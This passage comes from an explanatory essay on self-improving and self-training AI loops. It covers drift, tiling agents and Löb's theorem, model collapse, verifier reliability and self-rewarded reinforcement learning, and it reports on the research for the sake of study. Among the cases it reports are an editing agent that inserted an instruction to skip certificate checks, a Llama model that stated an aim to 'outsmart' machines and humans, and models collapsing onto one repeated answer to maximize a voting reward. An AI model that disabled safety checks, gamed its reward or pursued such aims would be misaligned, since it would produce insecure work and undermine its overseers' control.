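The full distance n × e is a worst case, in which all the steps go the same way. Steps in random directions partly cancel, so 100 random steps of 1 point on a single scale typically end about 10 points from the start. But the payment gives all of Gandhi's steps one direction, and selecting for a score can do the same in an improvement loop. The realistic agent avoids this drift because it requires each successor to be fully as good by the first utility function. Its tolerance e is therefore zero, which makes the worst-case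 distance zero for any number of steps.

Comparing neighbouring versions also cannot detect a fault they share. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent edits both a second agent and its own editing procedure. Some of the benchmark tasks used self-signed security certificates, which no outside authority vouches for. The editing agent then added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for unrelated tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. Comparing two successive versions that both contain the instruction would not reveal the fault, but comparing either with the version from before the self-signed certificate tasks could.

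Anchoring the comparison to the first version has a cost, because the cap applies equally to changes for the better.

### Why foresight changes Gandhi's answer

Whether Gandhi takes the first pill depends on how far ahead he looks. Suppose, by the original Gandhi's values, each million dollars does 1 unit of good and n pills do n²/10 units of harm, so the harm grows faster than the money.

| Pills taken | Good done by the money | Harm | Net value |
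|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 | −900 |

A short-sighted Gandhi compares taking one pill with taking none, values the pill at 0.9, and accepts. Each later Gandhi measures the harm from his own new starting point, so he also gets 0.9 and accepts. A far-sighted Gandhi foresees that if he takes the first pill, he will accept every later one too, so he values the first pill at −900 and refuses it. The two Gandhis have the same values and differ only in which consequences they count.

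This refusal assumes that the later Gandhis are short-sighted. If they all looked ahead, one of them would stop before the pills ran out. A Gandhi with 11 pills left would get 11 − 12.1 = −1.1 from taking them all, so he would refuse if he expected his successors to continue. Earlier Gandhis could then safely take a few pills, knowing that a later one would stop.

Refusing outright also gives up the 2.5 that five pills would have earned. Alexander therefore suggests a "Schelling fence", an arbitrary stopping point that becomes special because everyone treats it as the line. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. The friend is safer because the oath depends on the 95% Gandhi's wish to keep it, and he would like to move the fence to 90%. The friend takes no pills, so his standard does not change.

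### Measuring drift from the first version

In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) had a language model revise its own answers in a loop that included a comparison with the first version. They used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 189 tasks: 63 programming problems, 63 school mathematics problems and 63 questions that tempt the model to repeat popular misconceptions. In each cycle, the model produced an answer. The system scored it against a reference solution, checked it against explicit constraints, such as a ban on fabrication, and put the results into a prompt asking for an improved answer. All the improvement came from these prompts, over up to 20 cycles per task.

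Their Goal Drift Index measures how far an answer has moved from the initial model's answer to the same task:

GDI = 0.38 × semantic + 0.29 × distributional + 0.21 × structural + 0.12 × lexical.

The semantic part compares numerical representations of what the two texts mean, and the distributional part tracks how those representations shift across recent answers. The structural part covers length and layout, and the lexical part covers how often each word appears. Sahoo and colleagues fitted the weights and a threshold of 0.44 to a small set of answers that people had labelled as drifted or not. A run stops if the index passes the threshold, quality levels off, the risk of losing earlier gains becomes too high, or an answer breaks every constraint.

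| Tasks | First quality score | Final quality score | Relative gain | Mean drift index | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 18.3% | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 16.8% | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 3.8% | 0.354 | 170 |

Drift rose in the early cycles and levelled off by the third to fifth cycle. Fabrication accounted for 91 of the 170 violations on the truthfulness questions.

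It is unclear how much of this the safeguard achieved. Sahoo and colleagues did not run the loop without monitoring, and only state that an unmonitored loop would probably drift more. Some of their figures also conflict. They report that 27.5% of tasks converged in one passage and 91.5% in another, and that calibration used 6 tasks in one place and 18 in another.

The index also measures changes in text, which are only loosely related to changes in goals. Repairing a broken program can alter most of its lines, whereas changing "safe" to "unsafe" in a long answer barely alters its wording. The weights add to this problem because the semantic part, which runs from 0 to 1, adds at most 0.38 to the index and can never reach the threshold alone. Two texts with unrelated meanings score about 0.5, which adds only 0.19. However, a large change in meaning would probably raise the distributional part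 as well.

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that if the first version of the model is already misaligned, the drift index measures change from a bad starting point. In their experiment, the reference solutions, which are a grounded standard, determined whether an answer was right. The drift index only limited how far the model could move from its first version.

### The obstacle to proving a successor sound

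Errors can add up under any tolerance above zero, so a designer might allow none and demand a proof that the successor is sound. The Gödel machine takes a similar approach. This demand is hard to meet when the successor also acts on proofs.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, study agents that approve very similar successors, which approve similar successors in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. Suppose that an agent acts only when it can prove, in a formal theory T, that the action is safe, and that it wants to build a successor with the same rule. It needs to know that whenever the successor proves an action safe, the action really is safe. If φ is the statement that some action is safe, and □φ means "T proves φ", the agent must prove

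□φ → φ

for every action the successor might take.

Löb's theorem, a result in logic from the 1950s, makes this impossible for a useful successor. It applies to any theory that contains basic arithmetic, and it states that if T proves □φ → φ, then T already proves φ. A short proof uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency:

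1. Suppose that T proves □φ → φ.
2. Add the assumption that φ is false. The enlarged theory then proves that T does not prove φ.
3. But "T does not prove φ" is equivalent to "T together with not-φ is consistent". The enlarged theory has therefore proved its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory must be inconsistent. Since adding not-φ to T leads to a contradiction, T proves φ.

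The agent can therefore vouch for the successor's reasoning only about actions the agent has already proved safe, for which it did not need the successor. If it could prove the guarantee for every action, T would also prove every action safe, including the dangerous ones. Even an exact copy of the agent fails this test, although there may be nothing wrong with the copy. This strict form of successor endorsement excludes successors that deserve approval, while a tolerant form allows too much.

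An agent could avoid the theorem by checking each of its successor's actions individually, but that would defeat the purpose of building a better reasoner. *Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), addresses this case, where the successor may be far more intelligent than the agent that has to trust it. The agent can't predict everything a smarter successor would do, because it would then already be as smart, so it has to reason about the successor in general terms.

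One way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₁₀ can approve a successor that reasons in T₉. But after ten generations the successor reasons in T₀ and can approve nobody by this method. Each generation can also prove less than the one before it, which conflicts with the aim of self-improvement. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical constructions that avoid the obstacle, but they regarded the underlying puzzle as only partly solved. Limiting the agents' memory and speed does not remove the problem either, because a version of Löb's theorem holds for reasoners with limited resources.

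Dropping the demand for certainty is more promising. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would approve similar successors. Demski and colleagues sketch results of this kind for agents that maximize expected utility, using several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before seeing its evidence.

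If the system accepts probabilities, however, the risk of error accumulates again. If each approval independently has a 1% chance of letting through a flawed successor, the chance that 100 approvals are all sound is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To keep that chance at 99%, the risk per approval has to be about 0.01%.

### Can beliefs support one another?

Philosophers have debated the same question about beliefs. Coherentism is the view that a person is justified in holding a belief if it fits into a coherent system of other beliefs. Olsson's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003, revised 2025) presents two standard objections. The isolation objection is that there is no clear reason why coherence within a system of beliefs should tell us anything about the world outside it. The alternative systems objection is that any coherent system could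 have equally coherent rivals that contradict it. This matches the research assistant's situation, where several incompatible goals all passed the same test.

Critics also charge coherentists with reasoning in a circle. The usual reply, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology*, is that justification belongs first to the whole system and only then to single beliefs, which support one another. Even if this answers the charge of circularity, it does not answer the isolation objection, since a set of false beliefs can be just as coherent.

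Most leading coherentists have responded to the isolation objection by giving a special role to beliefs that are close to experience, such as what a person seems to see or remember. This connects the system of beliefs to the world, but philosophers often classify the resulting theories as weak foundationalism rather than pure coherentism. Weak foundationalism is the view that coherence can strengthen support that beliefs already have but cannot create it.

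In the 1980s Laurence BonJour argued that coherence could create support. If enough independent witnesses tell the same story, he held, the best explanation is that they are telling the truth, even if none of them had any credibility to begin with. Michael Huemer and Olsson later showed that this fails in the standard mathematics of probability. Let A be a claim, and let E₁ and E₂ be reports by two witnesses that A is true. If the reports are independent once the truth about A is given, then

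odds of A after both reports = odds of A before × [P(E₁ | A) / P(E₁ | not A)] × [P(E₂ | A) / P(E₂ | not A)].

A witness with no credibility is just as likely to assert A when it is false as when it is true, so each bracket equals 1 and the odds do not change.

The same formula applies to judge models. Suppose half of a system's answers are right and two independent judges approve the same answer.

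| Judges | Chance that the answer is right after both approve |
|---|---|
| Each approves 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones | 84% |
| Each approves 70% of all answers, right or wrong | 50% |
| The first is as in the top row, and the second copies it | 70% |

The judges agree in all three cases, but their agreement counts as evidence only in the top row, where each judge already had some connection to the truth and the judges did not share their errors. Two copies of one model are probably closer to the bottom row.

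Not all coherentists accept this argument. Huemer himself now rejects the usual definitions of independence and of a witness without credibility. He has shown that on his own definitions coherence can add support, but not that it must. Others, following Paul Thagard, deny that probability theory is the right framework, and Thagard's own account already gives observation reports some acceptability of their own. Further theorems show that even with credible and independent witnesses, no informative measure of coherence ensures that a more coherent set of reports is more likely to be true, other things being equal. Computer simulations by Staffan Angere suggest that for most measures the more coherent set is usually also more probable, so coherence may be a useful sign of truth without being a reliable one. Olsson also notes that incoherence is often a good reason to reconsider one's beliefs,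 and output agreement served that purpose in the multiplication example.

Yudkowsky defends a kind of self-examination that looks circular. He can only use his brain to decide whether to trust his brain. Even if he trusted a computer program instead, that would be his own decision. He concludes that people should use the best methods they currently have to examine every principle, including their principles of reasoning, and change any that fail. He distinguishes this from exempting an assumption from examination.

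It also differs from believing a sheet of paper that reads "Everything on this sheet of paper is true" and "The mass of a helium atom is 20 grams". The sheet supports itself, but there is no explanation of how its author could have learned the mass of a helium atom. Yudkowsky thinks a person can give such an explanation for trust in past experience, because natural selection would have eliminated brains that consistently expected the opposite of what usually happens.

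The minds that expect the opposite could follow Yudkowsky's advice too. They could examine their rule with all their ability and find it confirmed by every failure. Yudkowsky himself asks whether most minds generated at random and then made consistent would be wrong, and answers that people were not generated at random. This is a reasonable defence of human reasoning, but it depends on an ancestral environment that killed off bad reasoners regardless of how they judged their own reasoning. The defence applies to a self-improving system only to the extent that its standards were also selected by something independent of its own judgment of them.

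## How much outside correction does a self-training loop need?

Occasional or partial outside correction can be enough for a self-training loop, in which each model learns partly from text written by the previous one. Similarly, natural selection could correct human reasoning without testing every thought. Zenil and colleagues use a simple model to calculate how much correction a loop needs.

### Mixing in an outside reference

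Let P be the outside reference, for example the answers that competent people would write, and let Qₜ be the model after t rounds. Each round makes the next model a weighted average of the two:

Qₜ₊₁ = aₜP + (1 − aₜ)Qₜ.

The weight aₜ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly that round corrects the model. Subtracting P from both sides gives

Qₜ₊₁ − P = (1 − aₜ)(Qₜ − P),

so each round multiplies the remaining error by 1 − aₜ. After t rounds, the share of the initial error that remains is

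(1 − a₀)(1 − a₁) … (1 − aₜ₋₁).

Suppose people's answers average 200 words and the first model's average 300, an error of 100 words. With a constant weight of 0.1, the error after 20 rounds is 100 × 0.9²⁰, or about 12 words, and it keeps shrinking towards zero.

The weight can also fall over time. If round s, counted from 0, has weight 1/(s + 2), the weights are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the error is multiplied by 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, so after t rounds 1/(t + 1) of the original error remains, and the error still approaches zero even though the weight does too.

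Squaring those weights gives 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The share remaining after t rounds is then (t + 2)/(2(t + 1)), which never falls below one half. At least 50 of the 100 words therefore remain, even though every round applies some correction.

| Weight in round s | Error after 20 rounds | After 100 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 words | 0.003 words | 0 |
| 1/(s + 2) | 4.8 words | 1 word | 0 |
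| 1/(s + 2)² | 52 words | 50.5 words | 50 words |

The difference comes from the sum of the weights. Since 1 − a is never more than e⁻ᵃ, the remaining share of the error is at most e raised to minus the sum of the weights so far. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows slowly but without limit, so the error shrinks toward zero. The sum 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … never exceeds 0.65. When the sum is limited, part of the error remains unless some round has weight 1 and replaces the model outright.

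In this model, keeping the weight above some minimum is sufficient but not necessary. The current version of the paper corrects the stronger claim that a minimum is necessary.

In this model, P is correct by assumption, so even a loop that works perfectly can only become as good as its reference. The calculation therefore describes how to avoid drift but not how to improve on people.

### When every round adds new errors

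Real training also introduces errors of its own, because each round learns from a finite sample. Let x be the difference between the model's average answer length and the reference, and let each round add a fresh random error with variance v. The old error shrinks by the factor 1 − aₜ, which multiplies its variance by the square of that factor, so the variance V of x follows

Vₜ₊₁ = (1 − aₜ)²Vₜ + v.

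Without correction, the variance after t rounds is t × v. With a constant weight of 0.1, the variance settles where V = 0.81V + v, so V = v/0.19, or about 5.3v. The table also gives the typical error in words if each round adds about 10 words of random error (v = 100).

| Weight in round s | Variance after 20 rounds | After 100 rounds | Typical error after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20v | 100v | 100 words |
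| 0.1 | 5.2v | 5.3v | 23 words |
| 1/(s + 2) | 7.5v | 34v | 58 words |
| 1/(s + 2)² | 17.5v | 95v | 97 words |

The weights 1/(s + 2) removed the whole initial error, but here they don't stop error from accumulating. New errors keep arriving at full size while the correction weakens, and by round 100 the weight is below 1%. The variance grows without limit, at about a third of the uncorrected rate.

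A vanishing weight on the reference can still work if the samples grow fast enough for sampling noise to shrink faster than the weight. Zenil and colleagues show that it is enough for the sum of the weights, and the sample size times the weight, to grow without limit. In their example, the weight is 1/(t + 2) and the sample size is (t + 2)². If the weight is the share of examples drawn from the reference, that share falls from a half in the first round to about 1% in the hundredth, while the number of outside examples rises from 2 to 101.

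Unlike noise, a steady bias pushes answers in the same direction every round. If each round makes answers one word longer, an uncorrected loop adds 100 words in 100 rounds. Outside correction with a constant weight of 0.1 doesn't remove the cause of the bias, but it holds the excess at 10 words, because it then removes one word per round, as many as the bias adds.

### Model collapse

An uncorrected loop also loses variety. Suppose that 10% of the records in a medical data set describe a rare disease, and that each generation of a model learns only from 100 records sampled from the previous one. The disease might appear in 7 of those records, and the next model would learn a rate of 7%. Zenil and colleagues measure variety by the chance that two random records differ. Each round of sampling N records reduces this chance, on average, by the fraction 1/N. With N = 100, about 37% of the original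 variety remains after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 500. Because the sampling is unbiased, about 90% of such loops eventually lose the disease entirely, while in the other 10% every record eventually describes it.

In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to this danger, known as model collapse. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), they found that indiscriminate training on model output causes "irreversible defects".

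A reply from the same year, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, examined what happens when developers add synthetic data to their old data instead of replacing it. According to Zenil and colleagues' summary of the literature, keeping old data can prevent the damage that replacement causes.

The answer-length example shows why. Suppose each generation adds a batch of the same size to a pool and trains on the whole pool. The nth batch makes up 1/n of the pool, so its random error adds only v/n² to the variance of the average. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … sums to about 1.64, the variance never exceeds 1.64v, whereas under replacement it reaches 100v by the hundredth batch. Only the first batch came from people, so the random error stays bounded even as the human share of the pool falls towards zero. The pool gives less protection against bias. If each new batch is one word too long compared with the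 pool, the excess is only about 4 words after 100 additions, but it grows without limit.

Results in the 2026 literature still seem to conflict. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and says even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause it. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its data set grows. By contrast, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that a simple statistical model collapses when synthetic data fully replaces real data, but argues that keeping even 1% real data qualitatively changes the result.

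Much of this conflict comes from different definitions of collapse. In the noise model above, a constant weight of 1% holds the variance at about 50v, so the error no longer grows without limit. However, *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as an error significantly larger than the same amount of natural data would give. A loop stuck at 50v has collapsed by that definition, because one round of training on real data gives v.

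*Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) concludes from earlier work that the outcome depends on the quality of the first model, the proportion of real data retained and how the sample size changes, not on recursion alone. These are roughly the quantities in the calculations above. *SynthSentry* (2026) recounts experiments in which image generators, code models and language models collapsed or degraded. It is less clear whether released products have suffered. *Dream machine* (2026), a book on the creative economy and so a weaker source on this point, calls the evidence "mixed" and notes that most companies have not disclosed how much synthetic text they filter out.

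### Correction without human examples

The mixture model counts only correction that arrives as data. A verdict can also correct a loop in which the model writes every example itself. Suppose that a model gets 20% of its answers right, so the odds are 1 to 4, and that a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Among the accepted answers,

odds of being right = 1/4 × 0.90/0.10 = 9/4,

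which means that 69% are right. If the next model learns to reproduce the accepted answers, it improves without seeing a single human example. If the checker accepts right and wrong answers equally often, the odds stay at 1 to 4, however many answers it reviews. The share of human data is zero in both cases, so it cannot be what separates them.

*Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (Chojecki, 2025) describes how AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, was trained on Go. A neural network guides a search that plays complete games against itself. The rules score each finished game as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. Training then moves the network's predictions towards those results and its choice of moves towards the search's choices. If the network predicted 0.8 for a position and then lost, the squared error is (−1 − 0.8)² = 3.24, compared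 with 0.04 if it had won.

In formal mathematics, a proof checker takes the place of the rules. Minimo, a system from 2024, trains one agent to invent conjectures and another to prove them. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites Minimo as a predecessor.

This grounding covers only what the checker tests. A proof checker can detect an invalid step but not whether the theorem was worth proving. People also supplied the rules of Go and the axioms of mathematics, so a loop can use almost no human data and still depend on human choices.

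### Absolute Zero

Zhao and colleagues applied self-play to programming. In their system, a single language model invents and solves tasks, and Python determines the answers. Every task concerns a program, an input and the resulting output, such as a program that doubles a number, the input 3 and the output 6.

The model first proposes a program and an input. Python runs the program, and its output becomes part of the answer key. The system rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs on two runs. The model then attempts one of three kinds of problem:

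- Given the program and the input, it predicts the output.
- Given the program and the output, it finds an input. Python runs the program on the suggestion, and any input that gives the right output counts.
- Given half of a set of input and output pairs and a short description, it writes a program, which must also work on the hidden half.

A correct solution earns a reward of 1. The reward for proposing a task depends on how often the model solves it in repeated attempts. A task that the model always or never solves earns 0, and any other task earns 1 minus the success rate. If the model succeeds in 2 attempts out of 8, the proposal earns 0.75. The model's own ability therefore influences which tasks count as useful, but the model can't decide whether a given answer is correct.

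The loop started from one trivial example, a program that returns its input, and used no curated problems. "Zero data" describes only this stage of training, because the starting models had already learned from very large amounts of text and code. The table gives average scores on standard programming and mathematics tests, including scores for the best comparison model that Zhao and colleagues list for each starting model.

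| Starting model | Before | After Absolute Zero | After training on curated problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 | 44.3 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 20.5 |

Zhao and colleagues emphasize that their best model scored 50.4, compared with 48.6 for the best earlier one, but the two models had different starting points. In comparisons from the same starting point, Absolute Zero won once and lost twice. Still, it improved every model without any curated problems, and most of the gain for the two Qwen models was in mathematics, which the self-made tasks did not directly teach.

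The experiments do not isolate the effect of grounding, because no version of the loop replaced Python's check with the model's own judgment. Zhao and colleagues tested a version that trained the model only to solve tasks, not to propose them. Starting from plain Qwen2.5-7B, this version scored 45.4, compared with 46.8 for the full loop, so most of the gain did not depend on learning to invent better tasks.

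During training, the Llama model occasionally produced disturbing reasoning, including a stated aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this an "uh-oh moment" and concluded that such systems still need oversight. The Python check could not catch this kind of reasoning because it tested only whether outputs were correct.

### How reliable does the verifier have to be?

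Most judges are less reliable than Python or the rules of Go. Chojecki gives a general account of how their errors affect a loop made up of a generator that produces answers, a verifier that scores them and an updater that changes the model. If the verifier gives every answer the same score, as the function "return 1" does, the expected update is zero and the model does not systematically improve.

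For other verifiers, Chojecki derives a condition that guarantees an expected improvement from one small update:

ρ > (ηL/2) × (ρ² + 1/SNR(G) + 1/SNR(V)).

Here ρ measures how well the verifier's scores point towards real improvement, η is the size of the update, and L limits how sharply the effect of an update can change as the model moves. SNR(G) and SNR(V) are the signal-to-noise ratios of the generator and the verifier, the strength of the useful signal divided by that of the random error.

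Suppose that ρ = 1, ηL = 0.2 and the generator's noise is 8 times as strong as its signal. With a noise-free verifier, the right-hand side is 0.1 × (1 + 8) = 0.9, so the condition holds. If the generator also acts as the verifier and is equally noisy in that role, the right-hand side is 0.1 × (1 + 8 + 8) = 1.7, so the condition fails. Chojecki calls this the "Hallucination Barrier" and advises developers whose training has stalled to strengthen the verifier before the generator.

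The name overstates the result, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a loop that fails it may still improve. Halving the size of the update also reduces 1.7 to 0.85, which meets the condition again. Another of Chojecki's results shows more generally that whenever ρ is above zero, some range of small updates gives an expected gain. If random noise were the only problem, a model could therefore judge itself and use smaller updates, though it would learn more slowly.

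A more serious problem is systematic error, such as a misconception that a judge shares with the model it grades. The derivation assumes such errors are negligible, although Chojecki acknowledges that a model judging itself inherits its own blind spots. If an error pushes the model away from real improvement more strongly than the rest of the signal pushes it towards improvement, smaller updates only slow the decline. Averaging several judges does not help if they share the error.

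Chojecki also expects ρ to fall as training exploits the verifier's weaknesses, and therefore recommends periodically renewing the verifier with new human data, stronger teachers or better checks. This part of the theory is a heuristic, not a theorem. It agrees with the mixture model that correction needs to continue as long as new errors keep arriving.

### One outside check

In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) tested how a single outside check affects a model that keeps revising its own answer. The experiment changed only the model's input text, not its weights, so it concerns revision rather than training. It used 144 ten-step sequences, divided equally among GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The tasks were arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection. In every sequence the model reviewed and revised its previous answer, and in half of them it also received one outside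 check at the third step, such as a calculation or a verified fact.

The main measure was edit distance, the proportion of the text that changed from one step to the next. Without a check, it fell from 0.193 in the early steps to 0.087 in the later ones, a drop of 55%. The drop was 84% for Claude 3 Haiku and 37% for Gemini. In the sequences with a check, edit distance rose 28%, from 0.148 before the check to 0.190 just after.

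These figures are weak evidence about grounding because a model should also stop changing its answer once that answer is right. A check also gives the model new material, which would prompt some rewriting even if it were useless. The accuracy results are more informative. On arithmetic and code, accuracy without a check stayed flat or fell slightly, so the revisions were not converging on correct answers. All three models were small and are now old, and DeVilling notes that larger ones might behave differently.

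DeVilling recommends outside checks at regular intervals, and the mixture model supports repeating them. If one check removes 40% of an error and no later step brings in anything from outside, the other 60% remains through any number of revisions. But a calculation that supplies the correct answer may remove the whole error at once. The experiment doesn't show which happened, because DeVilling reports accuracy only for the sequences without a check.

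## What happens when a model is rewarded by its own verdicts?

A model can also train itself without an outside check by using its own verdicts as the reward. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question and receives a reward for each, and training adjusts its weights to make highly rewarded answers more likely. Normally an answer key or a program sets the reward. Researchers have tried basing the reward instead on a vote among the model's answers, the model's confidence, or the model's judgment of each answer.

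### Rewards for agreement and confidence

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the questions of a test without showing it the answers. Each question goes through the same steps:

1. The model writes 64 solutions.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each solution and counts how often each answer appears.
3. The most common answer becomes the label, which stands in for the correct answer.
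4. A solution earns 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
5. The model trains on 32 of the 64 solutions.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model specialised in mathematics, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on the easier MATH-500. Its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

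Some of the gain probably had little to do with mathematics. When Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 by difficulty, a smaller model initially scored 25.9% on the easiest problems and 36.3% on those of medium difficulty, so something other than difficulty was holding it back. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens (the word fragments a language model writes in). Training cut this to 624 and raised the score to 71.2%. On the hardest problems, the score rose much less, from 22.3% to 39.2%.

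Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, reward confidence instead, with a method called Intuitor. Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Intuitor measures how far these probabilities are from being all equal, and averages the result over the whole answer:

self-certainty = −(1/(n × V)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ log(V × pᵢⱼ).

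Here n is the number of tokens in the answer, V is the size of the vocabulary, and pᵢⱼ is the probability of token j at position i. If the vocabulary had only two tokens, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 would give a self-certainty of 0, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would give 0.51, and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 would give 1.61.

The model writes seven answers to each question. Intuitor scores each answer by the model's self-certainty, subtracts the group's average score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training therefore makes an answer more likely if the model was more confident in it than it was, on average, in the other six.

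The table shows how Qwen2.5-3B scored after training on 7,500 mathematics problems with different rewards. The first two tests cover mathematics, and the last two cover programming, which was not part of the training.

| Source of the reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Answer key | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
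| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Rewarding a model by voting worked almost as well as using the answer key in mathematics, and rewarding self-certainty worked best in programming. These figures suggest that a model can improve a good deal from its own verdicts.

### Why voting strengthens the majority answer

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. The majority of five samples is right whenever at least three of them are, which has probability

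10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68.

If the model is right only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.32. Taking more samples raises the first figure and lowers this one.

| Samples | Majority is right if the model is right 60% of the time | Majority is right if the model is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for questions with two possible answers. If the model's accuracy on a question is at least γ above one half, the chance that m votes produce a wrong label is at most e^(−2mγ²). If it is at least γ below one half, that chance is at least 1 − e^(−2mγ²). More votes reduce the effect of chance but cannot correct a wrong majority, and without outside information there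 is generally no way to determine whether the majority is right. When a question has many possible answers, voting can produce the right label at lower accuracy, because the right answer can win with far less than half the votes.

Training then makes the majority answer more likely. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) studies training with a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the previous version of the model. Fully optimizing the reward for one round of labels would multiply the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). If this factor is 2, an answer that starts at 60%, or odds of 1.5, rises to 75%, 86% and 92% over three rounds. If that answer is wrong and the right one has the remaining 40%, the right one falls to 25%, 14% and 8%.

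Real training moves only part of this distance at each step. He et al. prove that it still converges on a model that always gives the initial majority answer, if the majority never changes and each step increases its share. They call this sharpening. To test this, they trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. In 22 cases, training only increased the model's confidence in its initial top answer, whether right or wrong. In the other three, the top answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

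Making the model try more varied answers does not necessarily stop it from settling on a wrong one. Hwang and Hwang (2026) prove in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* that any exploration method that treats all answers alike preserves their order, so a wrong majority answer remains the most common. Sampling more randomly changes how fast the model settles on one answer, but not whether it does. A large enough bonus for rare answers can prevent this. They calculate that when training adds the bonus before rescaling the rewards, its weight must exceed 1/log(G − 1) for groups of G samples, or about 0.37 for 16 samples.

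On MATH-500, such a bonus raised the chance that at least one of 32 samples was right, but it lowered the accuracy of a single sample compared with plain voting. The bonus therefore helps mainly when something else, such as a checker, can pick out the right answer.

### Gains followed by collapse

Sharpening alone usually would not make a model worse. If the majority answer to every question stayed the same, accuracy would level off at the share of questions on which the first majority answer was right. That share is usually higher than the accuracy of a single sample. The experiments show both larger gains and severe losses, because training on one question changes the model's answers to others and so changes later labels.

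On AMC, another mathematics competition, Zuo and colleagues found that a model's majority votes became more accurate along with its answers. The model's average accuracy ended more than 20 points above the accuracy of its first majority votes.

Zuo and colleagues also explain how training can work when most labels are wrong. On AIME 2024, only 37% of the first labels were right, but 92% of the rewards matched what an answer key would have given. Suppose ten solutions contain the right answer once, one wrong answer twice, and seven other wrong answers once each. The most common answer becomes the label, so the label is wrong. But the seven other wrong answers still earn 0, as they should, so 70% of the rewards are correct. They call this a "lucky hit".

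The 92% figure makes the rewards look more useful than they are. In the example, the only two solutions that earn a reward are wrong, and a rule that gave every solution 0 would be correct 90% of the time. Scattered mistakes limit the damage from a wrong label, but training on that label still doesn't push the model towards the right answer.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used the same voting reward on ordinary training sets in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* and tested the model on separate competition problems. With each of the three training sets, the model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, peaked at roughly twice its initial accuracy. With two of them, its peak essentially matched that of a model trained with the correct answers. With the third, DAPO, a set of 17,398 harder problems, its accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then declined, while the model trained with correct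 answers kept improving.

The voting reward jumped just as accuracy fell. After the collapse, the model wrote almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every question. Always giving the same answer maximizes the voting reward, because the solutions then always agree. The collapse resembles the chess agent's switch to "return 1", except that here the model changed its answers, not the reward rule.

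He and colleagues looked for a self-derived reward that would avoid this fate. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five rewards, tuning the settings for each:

- Accuracy declined slowly with majority voting and self-certainty.
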